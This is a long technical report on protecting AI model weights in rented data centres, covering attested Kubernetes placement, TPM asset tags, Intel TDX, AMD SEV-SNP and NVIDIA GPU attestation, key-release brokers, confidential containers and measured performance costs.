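**Stage 0** establishes which machines count as trusted. As a server starts, it stores hashes of its firmware and operating system in a tamper-resistant chip, the trusted platform module (TPM). An attestation service compares the signed hashes with "golden" values recorded when the machine was in a known good state. Servers that match join a "trusted compute pool". NIST warns that these checks won't stop attacks from succeeding, though they should reveal unauthorised changes sooner. Unlike a TEE, they also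 don't hide memory contents from the provider.

**Stage 1** connects the pool to the controller. The attestation service reports each server's state to a management server, which makes the scheduler launch sensitive workloads only on servers that passed attestation. The system then periodically audits the servers.

**Stage 2** adds the asset tag, a description of the server that can include its location. During installation, somebody writes the tag into the TPM through a separate channel. Each time the server starts, it adds the tag to its measurements, so the signed report covers both the tag and the software. An intruder who later takes over the operating system can't change the location from Germany to the United States without being detected. NIST suggests checking each server frequently, for example every five minutes.

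In **Stage 3**, the owner stores an encrypted copy of the program. A key broker, a service that holds the decryption keys, releases the program's key only to a server with a good report and an acceptable tag. From this stage on, the scheduler is not the only component that can stop a badly placed workload from running.

**Stage 4** deals with the passwords and other secrets that a program needs to reach its data. Bartock and colleagues point out that in ordinary Kubernetes, anyone with access to the relevant part of the cluster, including cloud administrators, can read these secrets. In the prototype, each program receives a signed token that records its region, cluster, machine and software images, and whether the machine passed its checks. A separate store compares the token with its policy and delivers the secret straight into the program's memory. The token typically expires after one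 minute, so a stolen one is of little use.

The team built this on two clusters, one managing the other. When a node lost its trusted status, a policy on the managing cluster could either log the change or drain and remove the node. Ordinary Kubernetes lets a workload keep running after its node stops qualifying, and only the second setting prevents this.

The prototype was small, and most of its nodes were virtual machines. The team had to add a physical server with a TPM and the necessary Intel features before it could write hardware-based rules. The prototype was meant to show that the components work together, and it does, but it gives no evidence of how they would behave across thousands of servers owned by companies with different interests.

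The secure chip can show that a server's location tag hasn't changed since installation, but it can't show that the tag was correct to begin with. That depends on the installation process, which Bartock and colleagues write "must properly set the identity attributes" of every node. If the operator of a data centre in one country enters the name of another, the chip will still sign the tag. It will also keep signing the old tag after the server is moved to another country. Evidence of a machine's actual location would have to come from a measurement, such as the time signals take to reach it.

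### Intel's version

Intel offered the same idea as an add-on for Kubernetes. In *Trusted Workload Placement*, a program called the Integration Hub collects attestation reports and passes the results to the cluster, where they appear as labels. One label records whether the node is trusted, and others carry asset tags such as country, state or customer. A developer can then use Kubernetes' ordinary rules for choosing nodes to require a trusted node in Canada or the United States.

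The Hub fetches new reports every two minutes, so a node that fails its check can remain eligible for about that long. By default, a failed check affects only future placements that ask for a trusted node. An administrator can also taint untrusted nodes, which evicts the workloads running on them. Intel warns that if many servers reboot at once, or someone records the golden values wrongly, every node could become tainted, which would also evict the Intel services needed to fix the problem.

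A more serious security problem is that the check applies only to pods that go through the scheduler. Someone with enough access can assign a pod directly to a named node, bypassing Intel's controls. Intel makes the data-centre owner or the Kubernetes administrator responsible for securing the whole scheduling process. That is reasonable inside one company, but a model owner that rents space in another company's cluster may be relying on that administrator's honesty, which it hoped the hardware would make unnecessary.

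### Checking the rules automatically

Much simpler failures are also common. Developers usually write each workload's placement rules by hand, and the scheduler can't enforce a rule they forget to write. In 2025 Rossi and colleagues built a system that generates and checks these rules.

The developer adds one label to the workload, such as `data-sovereignty: eu`. Before the cluster accepts the request, a policy engine called OPA Gatekeeper translates the label into a full rule that allows only nodes in European regions. Gatekeeper then checks the request and rejects it if a required rule is missing or wrong. If the developer wrote the faulty rule, Gatekeeper returns an error message explaining how to fix it rather than correcting it, which could silently change what the developer meant. When a company changes its central policy, the same check finds workloads that now break it and need to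 move.

Rossi and colleagues tested this on a cluster with five worker nodes. The system correctly handled requests that needed no rule, requests that lacked a required rule, and requests whose rule contained a mistake. They then simulated a cluster of 1,000 nodes to measure the delay. The policy engine added between 1 and 2 milliseconds per request. Choosing a node usually took barely any longer, but for the slowest 1% of requests under the data-sovereignty rule it took 4.3 milliseconds instead of 1.7. Loading a large model takes far longer, so these delays are no reason to skip the checks.

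The system checks that the request contains the right rule, but not that a node labelled as European is in Europe. Rossi and colleagues list accurate labels among the open challenges and suggest tools that detect a machine's hardware features and label it accordingly. Their threat model covers vulnerable programs that share a machine with sensitive ones, but not a dishonest operator, against whom a correctly formed request gives no protection.

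### Who writes the labels

In early versions of Kubernetes, each node had full control over its own labels. This made new machines easy to add, because a node could label itself when it joined. Kubernetes' *Bounding Self-Labeling Kubelets* describes how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose a company reserves certain nodes for an application that handles personal data. An intruder who controls any other node can give it the reserved group's label, and the scheduler will then send the application and its personal data to that node. The intruder can capture secrets such as the private key of the company's website in the same way.

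Kubernetes' developers responded by reserving a group of labels that only cluster administrators can set. They phased in the change from version 1.13 to 1.19, and an administrator has to switch on the plugin that enforces it. According to Sidero Labs' *Node Labels*, part of the documentation for an operating system built to run Kubernetes, nodes can still set some labels themselves, including zone and the region label that Rossi and colleagues use for European data. A company that relies on the standard region label for a legal requirement should check its value and then copy it into a reserved label. The scheduling documentation also warns that the values of the standard labels depend on the cloud provider and are "not guaranteed to be reliable".

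Reserved labels stop a compromised node from labeling itself falsely, but they don't help if the administrator applies false labels or an intruder has stolen the administrator's password. A person or company has to assert that a machine is in Germany or belongs to the secure pool, and every later step in the loop relies on that assertion without checking it. With rented machines, the provider usually makes the assertion, and the model owner may want to guard against the provider.

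### When the provider runs the control plane

The provider often operates the controller too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell managed Kubernetes, in which the customer submits workloads and the provider runs the API server, the scheduler and etcd. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) explains that the customer can't attest this control plane because it doesn't run in a TEE that the customer can check. Someone at the provider could change the scheduler's rules or the labels it reads, and the customer would see only what the same control plane reported.

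*If it's shared, it's vulnerable* (Kaiser, 2026) makes the same point about clusters that several customers share. Kaiser, an engineer at NVIDIA, says each customer can attest its own confidential virtual machines, but no customer's attestation covers the scheduler, the API server or etcd. Controlling the scheduler also helps an attacker who can't read a protected machine's memory directly, because some attacks work only from a program on the same physical processor, and Kaiser points out that the scheduler can place the attacker there. Kaiser's remedy is to give each customer its own machines and its own control plane. Customers would lose much of the flexibility that makes shared clouds cheap, although a frontier developer that fills whole servers with a single model may already have the machines to itself.

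A customer that runs its own control plane can also attest it. Asad and colleagues cite Constellation, an Edgeless Systems product that puts an entire cluster, including the control plane, inside confidential virtual machines. The customer then has to maintain the Kubernetes control plane instead of paying the provider to do it.

Asad and colleagues, whose company sells confidential computing, prefer to keep the managed service and assume that its control plane may be hostile. In their C8s design, the control plane still chooses nodes and starts pods, but confidentiality doesn't depend on it. Each node runs inside a TEE and carries a signed list of approved software. When the control plane tells a node to run a program, the node hashes the program and starts it only if the hash is on the list. A corrupt administrator therefore can't run a weight-copying program next to the model. The administrator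 can still shut the model down, refuse to start it or choose an inconvenient machine, because the design relies on the control plane to keep the service running.

This division of labour is sensible because a controller only decides where a workload is sent. It can't stop someone who steals a readable copy of the weights from running them elsewhere. In the three-site example, the false label sends the closed model to the new GPU cloud whether or not the model's files are encrypted. If the files are readable, the developer has lost control of its weights. If they are encrypted, and whoever holds the key checks the machine independently of its label, the model fails to start and the developer finds out that the label is false.

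## How hardware proves what is running on another company's machine

Whoever holds the key to an encrypted model can check what a machine is running without relying on its label, by demanding an attestation from the machine's own processor. Suppose a model owner rents an eight-GPU server from a cloud company whose administrators it doesn't trust. Before sending any weights, the owner wants to know what the server is running, based on evidence that those administrators can't fake.

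### From power-on to a signed report

For confidential virtual machines, the big cloud providers mostly use Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). A hypervisor normally creates each virtual machine itself, but under TDX it has to call the TDX module, a small Intel program that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. *Confidential Kubernetes Deployment Models* (2025) states that only software in this mode can use the keys that protect the virtual machines. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's private memory with those keys, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.

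Measurement starts before the virtual machine runs its first instruction. The TDX module hashes the machine's initial contents as the hypervisor loads them. These contents are usually the virtual firmware, the program that starts the operating system. The firmware then hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running it, and each later stage can measure the next in the same way.

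Once the machine is running, the owner sends it a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. Software in the machine passes the nonce to the TDX module and gets back a report containing the nonce and the measurements. The virtual machine then sends the report to the quoting enclave, a separate protected program on the same server, which signs it (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026). Intel calls the signed report a quote. Because the nonce is new, the provider can't answer with a quote from before somebody changed the machine.

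The owner must now check that the signature came from a real Intel chip. The key that signed the quote has a certificate signed by a second key, which belongs to that particular processor and is itself certified by Intel. The owner follows this chain up to Intel's root certificate, which it already has. The cloud provider signs nothing in this chain. Even if it replaced all the ordinary software on the server, it could not produce a valid quote for measurements the chip never took.

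Finally, software called a verifier checks the evidence by comparing the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes the owner expects. An owner can run its own verifier or use a service. Google Cloud offers its own service and also supports Intel's, for customers who want a different company to do the checking. If the owner considers the cloud provider a possible attacker, a verifier run by that provider is little help, because its staff could approve a compromised machine. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, which VentureBeat reported, 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations, and only 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production.

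### What a verifier reads in an Intel report

A TDX quote consists of fields of fixed length. These matter most to a model owner:

| Field | Contents | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Hash of the virtual machine's initial contents | It matches the expected firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Four registers for later measurements, such as the kernel and its start-up options | They match the approved start-up sequence |
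| TDATTRIBUTES | Settings of the virtual machine | Debug mode is off, because the host could otherwise read the memory |
| MRSEAM and TEE_TCB_SVN | Hash and security version of the TDX module | Intel has fixed all known holes in this version |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software in the machine chooses | They include the nonce and usually the hash of a public key |

The public key in the last row ties the quote to a particular connection. The owner encrypts its secrets with that key, and only the virtual machine that produced the quote can decrypt them.

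MRTD never changes after launch. Software in the virtual machine can add to the four runtime registers, but it can't overwrite them. Each addition replaces a register's value *R* with

*R*_new = SHA-384(*R*_old ‖ *h*),

where *h* is the hash of the new item, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. If the machine loads a kernel and then a driver, the final value depends on both hashes and on their order. An intruder who loads another program and records it can't restore the approved value afterwards, because that would mean finding an input that produces a chosen hash. The verifier takes a log of everything the machine claims to have loaded, repeats the calculation and checks that it arrives at the same value.

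### How AMD's report differs

AMD builds a separate security processor into its server chips. This processor hashes the memory pages that go into a new virtual machine and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that AMD has certified for that chip. The report also gives the firmware version and shows whether debug mode is on.

SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so the verifier gets much less information about what happens after launch. A basic SEV-SNP report covers only the virtual firmware. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to extend it, called measured direct boot. The firmware contains hashes of the approved kernel, its initial files and its start-up options, which are added before launch, and it checks each component against them as it loads. Because the security processor has hashed the firmware with these hashes inside, its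 one measurement covers the whole start-up.

To record anything after launch, an SEV-SNP machine needs a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates a TPM chip. The owner also has to check where that software runs, because the provider controls the record if the host runs it outside the machine's encrypted memory.

### Bringing an NVIDIA GPU into the protected area

The evidence described so far covers only the main processor, but the weights are in the GPUs most of the time. According to elsiejang1, NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with its own confidential mode, which it gained in 2023.

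NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU in the factory and never exposes it to software. When the GPU starts, it creates a second key for signing attestation reports and certifies it with the factory key. Schambach and colleagues describe how a verifier checks such a report. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, traces the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them. It then reads the GPU's driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for those versions, and compares each measurement in the report with the list. NVIDIA also offers a service that checks the reports from the GPU and the main processor together.

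*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that once the check succeeds, the GPU releases the session keys it shares with the virtual machine. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data again and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. Commands to the GPU are also encrypted. On Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, traffic between GPUs in the same server over NVIDIA's NVLink connections is encrypted too.

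It is less clear what protects the weights once they are in the GPU's own memory. According to elsiejang1, the H100 relies on access control, which blocks outside requests to read the memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. Some details of the commands also stay readable. Asad and Grunseid write that Blackwell keeps data encrypted in GPU memory too, but the encrypted paths they list are all links between chips, and they tested speed rather than security. Their statement alone isn't enough to show that the weights are safe from a technician who physically probes the memory.

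Google Cloud already rents confidential virtual machines that pair AMD processors with Blackwell GPUs. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service to keep users' AI requests secret from the operator, and in June 2026 it extended the service to another company's machines. Google Cloud (2026) announced that it and Apple had built the new serving platform with help from Intel and NVIDIA.

### When a model needs several servers

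NVIDIA's confidential mode covers up to eight GPUs in one Blackwell server. Each B200, the GPU Asad and Grunseid tested, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold about 1.46 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights fits if each weight takes one byte, with room left for users' conversations, but not if each takes two. The largest models, which have a few trillion weights, fit only if the developer compresses them heavily.

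A bigger model runs on several servers that have to exchange data. Normally the network card reads GPU memory directly, using GPUDirect RDMA, but confidential mode blocks this. According to Asad and Grunseid, the data has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, then to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU, with encrypted copying at both ends. One processor core does the encryption for each GPU, which limits the speed to about 10 gigabytes per second. Many large services also read prompts on one group of servers and write answers on another, so they have to move a lot of intermediate data from the first group to the second. Asad and Grunseid expect confidential mode to make this considerably harder but did not measure the effect.

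Security is also harder with multiple servers, because each one signs its own report. The owner has to check every report and make sure that the servers accept data only from one another.

A newer standard, TDISP, should remove the detour through the bounce buffers by letting a virtual machine admit a GPU or network card directly into its protected area. The B200 system did not yet support it. VentureBeat has reported on encryption across a whole rack of Rubin chips, NVIDIA's next generation. Goldstuck reported in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS put Rubin servers on sale in December 2026. Customers still have to find out whether the cloud provider lets them turn on confidential mode.

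### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Claude also runs on Google's and Amazon's own chips, for which there is much less evidence. A Google representative confirmed to elsiejang1 in October 2025 that TPUs did not support confidential computing. Google's seventh-generation TPU checks its own firmware at start-up, but elsiejang1 found no public documentation of memory encryption on the chip.

In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, a version of its newest chip designed for confidential inference. AMD, which supplies the main processors, calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The system checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. Weights and prompts stay encrypted in the main processor's memory and on the way to the TPU. AMD describes their protection during processing on the TPU only as "hardware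 isolation", which sounds more like the H100's access control than like encrypted memory.

Customers can't use the TPU 8tx yet. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed it as "Coming soon" in mid-November, and Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* noted that Google had given no specifications, prices or shipping dates. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Google's documentation said customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. So a developer serving a model on TPUs in December 2026 has to trust Google's internal controls.

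Amazon relies on Nitro for every type of chip. The company claims zero operator access, and its engineer Wilson (2026) supports this in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* by pointing out that the hypervisor has no command line. Since 2025, customers have been able to attest the software on their virtual machines. In 2026, Amazon added an isolation component with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof covering leaks from one virtual machine to another.

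Amazon designs the hardware, writes the firmware and certifies the keys behind Nitro's attestations, so a model owner that wants protection from Amazon's management would be relying on Amazon's own evidence. With Intel's TDX, the owner has to trust Intel instead, which doesn't run the data centre. AWS also rents machines with AMD's SEV-SNP, which AWS says gives each virtual machine its own memory encryption key, but that protection covers the main processor and not the accelerator.

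Wilson says that Nitro enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators but doesn't name Trainium or say whether the attestation covers machines that contain it. According to Rama (2024), AWS said in April 2024 that Trainium2 would support the "end-to-end encrypted flow" it was developing with NVIDIA for Blackwell. elsiejang1's survey of the chips in early 2026 still found no public documentation of memory encryption on Trainium comparable to NVIDIA's confidential mode. The December announcements that Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* describes were about speed, memory and power. Since most Bedrock inference runs on Trainium, this gap matters more for Claude than any in NVIDIA's products.

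Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed a fallback for accelerators without their own protection, in which a TEE on the main processor controls access to the accelerator. According to elsiejang1, they acknowledged that this isn't fully secure and that side channels, such as timing, might leak data. AMD's Instinct GPUs worked in a similar way at the time of the survey.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured the overhead of confidential computing on one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same disks and GPUs, once with TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode on and once with both off.

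| Model | GPUs | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard serving software | 34 to 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | Standard software, but the model's design prevents overlapping work | 2 to 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Patched software | Under 1% in most tests of rising load; 6.5% for the worst mix of lengths |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 8 | Patched, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8 to 3.6% |
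| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | Patched, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | Patched, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. The delay comes from communication, and with one GPU, mostly from sending commands to it. Each command takes 3.5 microseconds to send normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, so *n* commands per step add roughly *n* × 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid checked this with a 9-billion-weight Qwen model in vLLM, a popular serving program. vLLM sends about 185 commands per step for this model, so the expected delay is about 2.2 milliseconds. They measured a delay of 2.28 milliseconds, added to a normal step of 4.51.

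Software can reduce this slowdown by bundling the commands. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long, but bundling the whole step into a single command cut the increase to 4%. The heavy loss in the first row of the table has a related cause. Ordinary serving software copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy. The patches move this copying to a separate thread, but they were not yet standard in the serving programs that most companies install.

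Encrypting NVLink traffic between several GPUs causes a slowdown that patches can't remove. In the most common exchange, where every GPU combines its results with the others', speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. The paper reports this as a 10% loss, but its own figures give 16%. Reading a prompt involves far more of this traffic than writing an answer, which is why requests with short answers slow down most. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

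The paper also reports that the loss for MiniMax falls to about 1% at 2,048 tokens, but that figure comes from a single run. Ten repeats at the same settings, five in each of two sessions, gave about 3%, which is the safer number to plan with. The slowdown is larger in training, where each step takes 11 to 13% longer on eight GPUs and 24% longer for one model in a compressed number format.

NVIDIA reports similar results for its newer B300 GPUs. It ran Qwen3.5-397B on SGLang, another serving program, with the patches included, and tested 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0 to 3.6% for prompts of 8,192. NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%", which is close to its best case, but customers would get 92.5% at 128 simultaneous requests with short prompts.

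On the older H200, Schambach and colleagues measured much larger losses, 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time and 35% when it handled 64 at once. They used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, so the fixed delays took up much of each step. Both these results and the 10 to 20% loss that Jain and colleagues gave as typical are consistent with the Blackwell figures. A frontier developer with large models and engineers who can patch its software should expect losses near the low end, while a company that installs a standard package may well lose a third of its capacity.

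Starting up also takes longer. In one test, the speed of copying data onto a GPU dropped from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. At those speeds, loading a one-terabyte model spread over eight GPUs would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4, if all eight load at once. That delay is tolerable for a server that then runs for days, but less so for one that has to start quickly when demand jumps. Confidential mode also disables detailed timing on the GPU because it could leak secrets, so engineers lose their usual tools for finding slow code.

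### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation proves that particular code started on a genuine chip with particular settings, provided that nobody has stolen the chip's signing key or substituted another machine's report. The owner still has to decide whether that code is safe. If the approved serving software has a bug that lets a user read memory, its hash will still match while the weights leak.

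Approved software may also include a means of access that the owner overlooked. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use the ordinary command `kubectl exec` to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this access because the session runs inside the virtual machine. In their EnclaveX system, each application must pass its own attestation before it receives any secrets, and the operating system can't copy memory. They found no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine itself.

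Attestation can also miss changes made after launch. NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up, but a model server may run for weeks. Galanou and colleagues explain that during that time a configuration tool can loosen the firewall, or Kubernetes can add a program next to the model, without changing the launch measurement. Intel's runtime registers help only if software in the machine records such events in them. Galanou and colleagues built a system that records these events on AMD machines. Its monitoring programs are part of the launch measurement, so a verifier can tell that nobody has replaced them, and each customer on a shared machine can choose which events to log. An owner still has to request new evidence regularly and know what a normal log looks like.

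The firmware is the hardest part for an outsider to check, because the provider usually supplies it. *Confidential Kubernetes Deployment Models* compared the three largest clouds in September 2025. AWS published the source code of the firmware for its SEV-SNP machines, with instructions for calculating the expected measurement. Google explained how to verify the measurement from the finished firmware file, for both AMD and Intel machines, but did not publish the source code. Microsoft's Azure did not support calculating the measurement independently.

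An owner with the firmware's source code can read what the firmware does and confirm that it produces the hash in the report. An owner with only the compiled file can confirm the hash but would have to reverse-engineer the file to learn what it does. An owner with neither can tell little more than whether the firmware has changed. On an Intel machine, later measurements also depend on the firmware, because it hashes the kernel. Malicious firmware could start an altered kernel and record the hash of the approved one.

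## Releasing the decryption key only to an approved machine

Attestation can't stop a provider from running a machine with altered firmware, even if the machine fails every check. The checks matter only if the machine needs something the model owner can withhold, and the obvious choice is the key that decrypts the weights.

If the owner encrypts the weights before they leave its systems, the encrypted file can be stored in a bucket at any provider or on a customer's disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept weaker security for that storage than for the TEE, because nobody can use the file without the key. The key is much easier to guard than the weights, since it is typically 32 bytes, while the weights may fill a terabyte at each of dozens of sites. A thief could still take an encrypted copy and keep it until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.

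### The exchange, step by step

The usual method uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, held by the key broker, encrypts the data key. The steps below follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design and add the fresh challenge from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

1. The owner generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it. A cipher such as AES-256-GCM also detects changes, so an altered file won't decrypt.
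2. The owner encrypts ("wraps") the data key with the wrapping key and stores the result next to the weights. It also has to destroy or lock away any readable copy left over from training.
3. The provider copies the encrypted weights to a server and starts the loader inside a TEE. When the loader asks for the key, the broker sends it a nonce.
4. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, of which the private one never leaves the TEE. It obtains an attestation containing the nonce and the temporary public key, and sends this to the broker along with the wrapped data key.
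5. The broker checks the attestation against the owner's policy.
6. If everything matches, the broker unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. The loader then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The provider's ordinary software carries these messages but can't read the key in them. The loader contains no secrets, because the provider could extract them by reverse-engineering the program. The same loader can also work for many models, so the owner doesn't have to approve a new hash every time it releases one.

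### The release condition

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, write the decision in step 5 as a logical formula. Their service runs a small private adapter, a set of extra weights that specialises a public model, on a rented Intel server. The adapter's owner releases the key only if this is true:

CryptoValid(*Q*) ∧ PlatformAllowed(*Q*, *π*) ∧ ApplicationAllowed(*Q*, *L*, *w*, *π*) ∧ BindingMatches(*Q*, *c*)

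Here ∧ means "and", *Q* is the signed quote, *π* is the owner's policy, *L* is the log of what the machine loaded at start-up, *w* is the workload's name, and *c* is the set of details that identify the current connection.

| Term | What the owner checks | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoValid | The signature and certificates lead back to Intel, and Intel hasn't revoked them | The provider invents a quote for a machine without a TEE |
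| PlatformAllowed | The firmware version is acceptable and debug mode is off | The provider runs the approved program on a genuine chip with a known hole, or watches it in debug mode |
| ApplicationAllowed | The measurements and start-up log match the approved values | The provider swaps the loader for a program that copies the weights out |
| BindingMatches | The quote belongs to this connection, with its nonce and public key | The provider replays an old quote, or uses another machine's quote to get the key for itself |

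Li and colleagues tried this on real TDX hardware with three normal starts and two in which they had changed the program or the start-up options. The altered machines received no secrets, even though the changed program still reported its old name. This small test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and no GPU. It shows that the logic works on a real chip, but not how well it would withstand a skilled attacker.

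The test also showed that PlatformAllowed can be hard to satisfy. A strict policy would require Intel's status for the platform to be "UpToDate", but the cloud server's status was "OutOfDate", so Li and colleagues changed their policy to accept it. A commercial model owner also couldn't update the provider's firmware, so it would have to either refuse the site and lose the capacity or accept a platform that may have known vulnerabilities.

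### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the service that holds the wrapping key. The most convenient is the hosting cloud's key management service, which can already check attestations from that cloud's TEEs on some clouds. But the condition for releasing the key is then a cloud account setting that an administrator can change.

In their example, an attacker takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them. With a simple edit to the key's policy, the attacker gains permission to decrypt the weights, and then asks the key service to do so. The attacker never interacts with the TEE, which works correctly throughout.

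The provider needs even less, since it runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that it could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. Leaving the key with the provider therefore does little to protect an owner against Habryka's scenario, in which a cloud company's management organises the theft.

The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, in its own building or at another cloud. Taking over the account at the hosting provider is then no longer enough to get the key. But the owner has to secure a connection over the internet, build a service that never leaks its keys, and write software that checks attestations correctly. A mistake in those checks could let a malicious loader pass. If the service runs on a virtual machine rented from another cloud, that cloud's staff may be able to reach the key, although they would also need a copy of the encrypted weights.

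The remaining option is to run the key service inside the inference TEE, so that the key originates there and never leaves. RAND's conditions for SL4 effectively require this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key. Such a TEE could run continuously with the key in its encrypted memory, but a restart would erase the key. A key that never leaves one TEE also can't decrypt the weights in another, so with dozens of sites, each would need its own key and its own encrypted copy of the weights, or the TEEs would have to attest to one another before sharing a key.

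kvant.cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) describes the provider's own cloud service, which mixes these approaches. Customers' workloads run in TEEs on ordinary servers, while the key broker runs in a different make of TEE on an IBM mainframe. The provider says its own administrators cannot reach the broker. A customer who accepts this is trusting IBM's hardware and the provider's account of how it set up the system.

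For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. This suits a few servers that rarely restart, but works poorly with a controller that starts new copies of the model whenever demand rises, because a person or program would have to keep reconnecting the service.

### Confidential containers in Kubernetes

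A container is a packaged program that normally shares its machine's operating system with other containers, so whoever administers the machine can look inside it. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, runs each Kubernetes pod in its own small virtual machine inside a TEE. Kubernetes still schedules the pod like any other, and developers don't have to rewrite their applications.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how such a pod gets a key. An agent inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to the broker. An attestation service checks the evidence, and can send the GPU's part to NVIDIA. If the evidence passes, the agent receives a token and uses it to request the key. Another program in the virtual machine receives the key and passes it to the model's container.

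According to kvant.cloud, the broker uses an attestation policy to determine whether a workload is trustworthy and a resource policy to determine which secrets a trustworthy workload may have. For example, a developer could approve one loader for all its models but reserve the key to the most capable model for pods with a particular configuration.

This works because the pod's security settings are part of its attestation. These settings include the broker's address, the rules for accepting signed container images, and a list of commands the host may send into the pod. Software in the virtual machine enforces the list, so it can refuse `kubectl exec`, which Schambach and colleagues found could open a privileged session inside a confidential virtual machine.

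kvant.cloud illustrates the design with an imaginary administrator who controls the whole cluster. The administrator tries `kubectl exec`, and the pod refuses. They edit the settings to allow it, but this changes the hash in the attestation, so the restarted pod gets no key. They substitute a container image that sends out the contents of memory, and the signature check inside the pod rejects it. This is a provider's explanation of its product and not a report of an attack test, but each refusal follows from how the parts work.

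The administrator still controls some inputs. NVIDIA warns that environment variables and configuration files from Kubernetes are untrusted unless the broker delivers them as sealed secrets. If the serving software read its logging server's address from an ordinary environment variable, the administrator could redirect the logs without changing any measured code.

### NVIDIA's division of trust

NVIDIA's 2026 reference design combines these parts for developers who want to put secret weights in a customer's data centre or cloud. It specifies what each party does and what it must never receive. The table summarises the list in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*.

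| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the model owner) | Define the approved workload | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs |
| Customer | Decide which data may go in and what the logs may keep | Readable weights or their keys |
| Platform operator | Launch the workload properly and keep it available | Readable weights, keys or decrypted memory |
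| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Write it correctly and patch it | The keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Enforce the release policy and keep an audit record | Control of the host or the virtual machine, by default |

The parties agree on signed files, measurements, permitted network connections and the release policy, without needing to see all of each other's source code. NVIDIA says that demanding customers may still want a source review or an outside audit.

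The last row of the table matters most for the weights, because the key-release authority can decrypt them. In NVIDIA's sequence, the model provider uploads its keys and the policy to an "on-prem" key service. If the customer's staff administer that service, the arrangement has the weakness that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe: someone other than the model owner controls the key, restrained only by software rules. The design doesn't require the customer to administer the service. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a validated version with key management from the security company Fortanix, which sells its products both as a hosted service and for on-premises installation. A model owner should settle who administers the key service before shipping anything.

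The hardware requirements are also narrow. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000 among the supported GPUs, alongside certain AMD and Intel server processors. The design does not protect weights on TPUs or Trainium. Every GPU in a server has to be in confidential mode, and a workload that uses more than one GPU has to use all the GPUs in the server. This matters little for frontier models, which usually fill whole servers anyway.

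According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already use the underlying technology, confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs, to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard for the same problem in September 2026. Under its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), the model's builder signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them. "WCM protects the model from the customer," one of OPAQUE's executives told Help Net Security (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The exchange is much like the six steps above, but its specification is published, so developers could avoid designing their own protocol for every customer.

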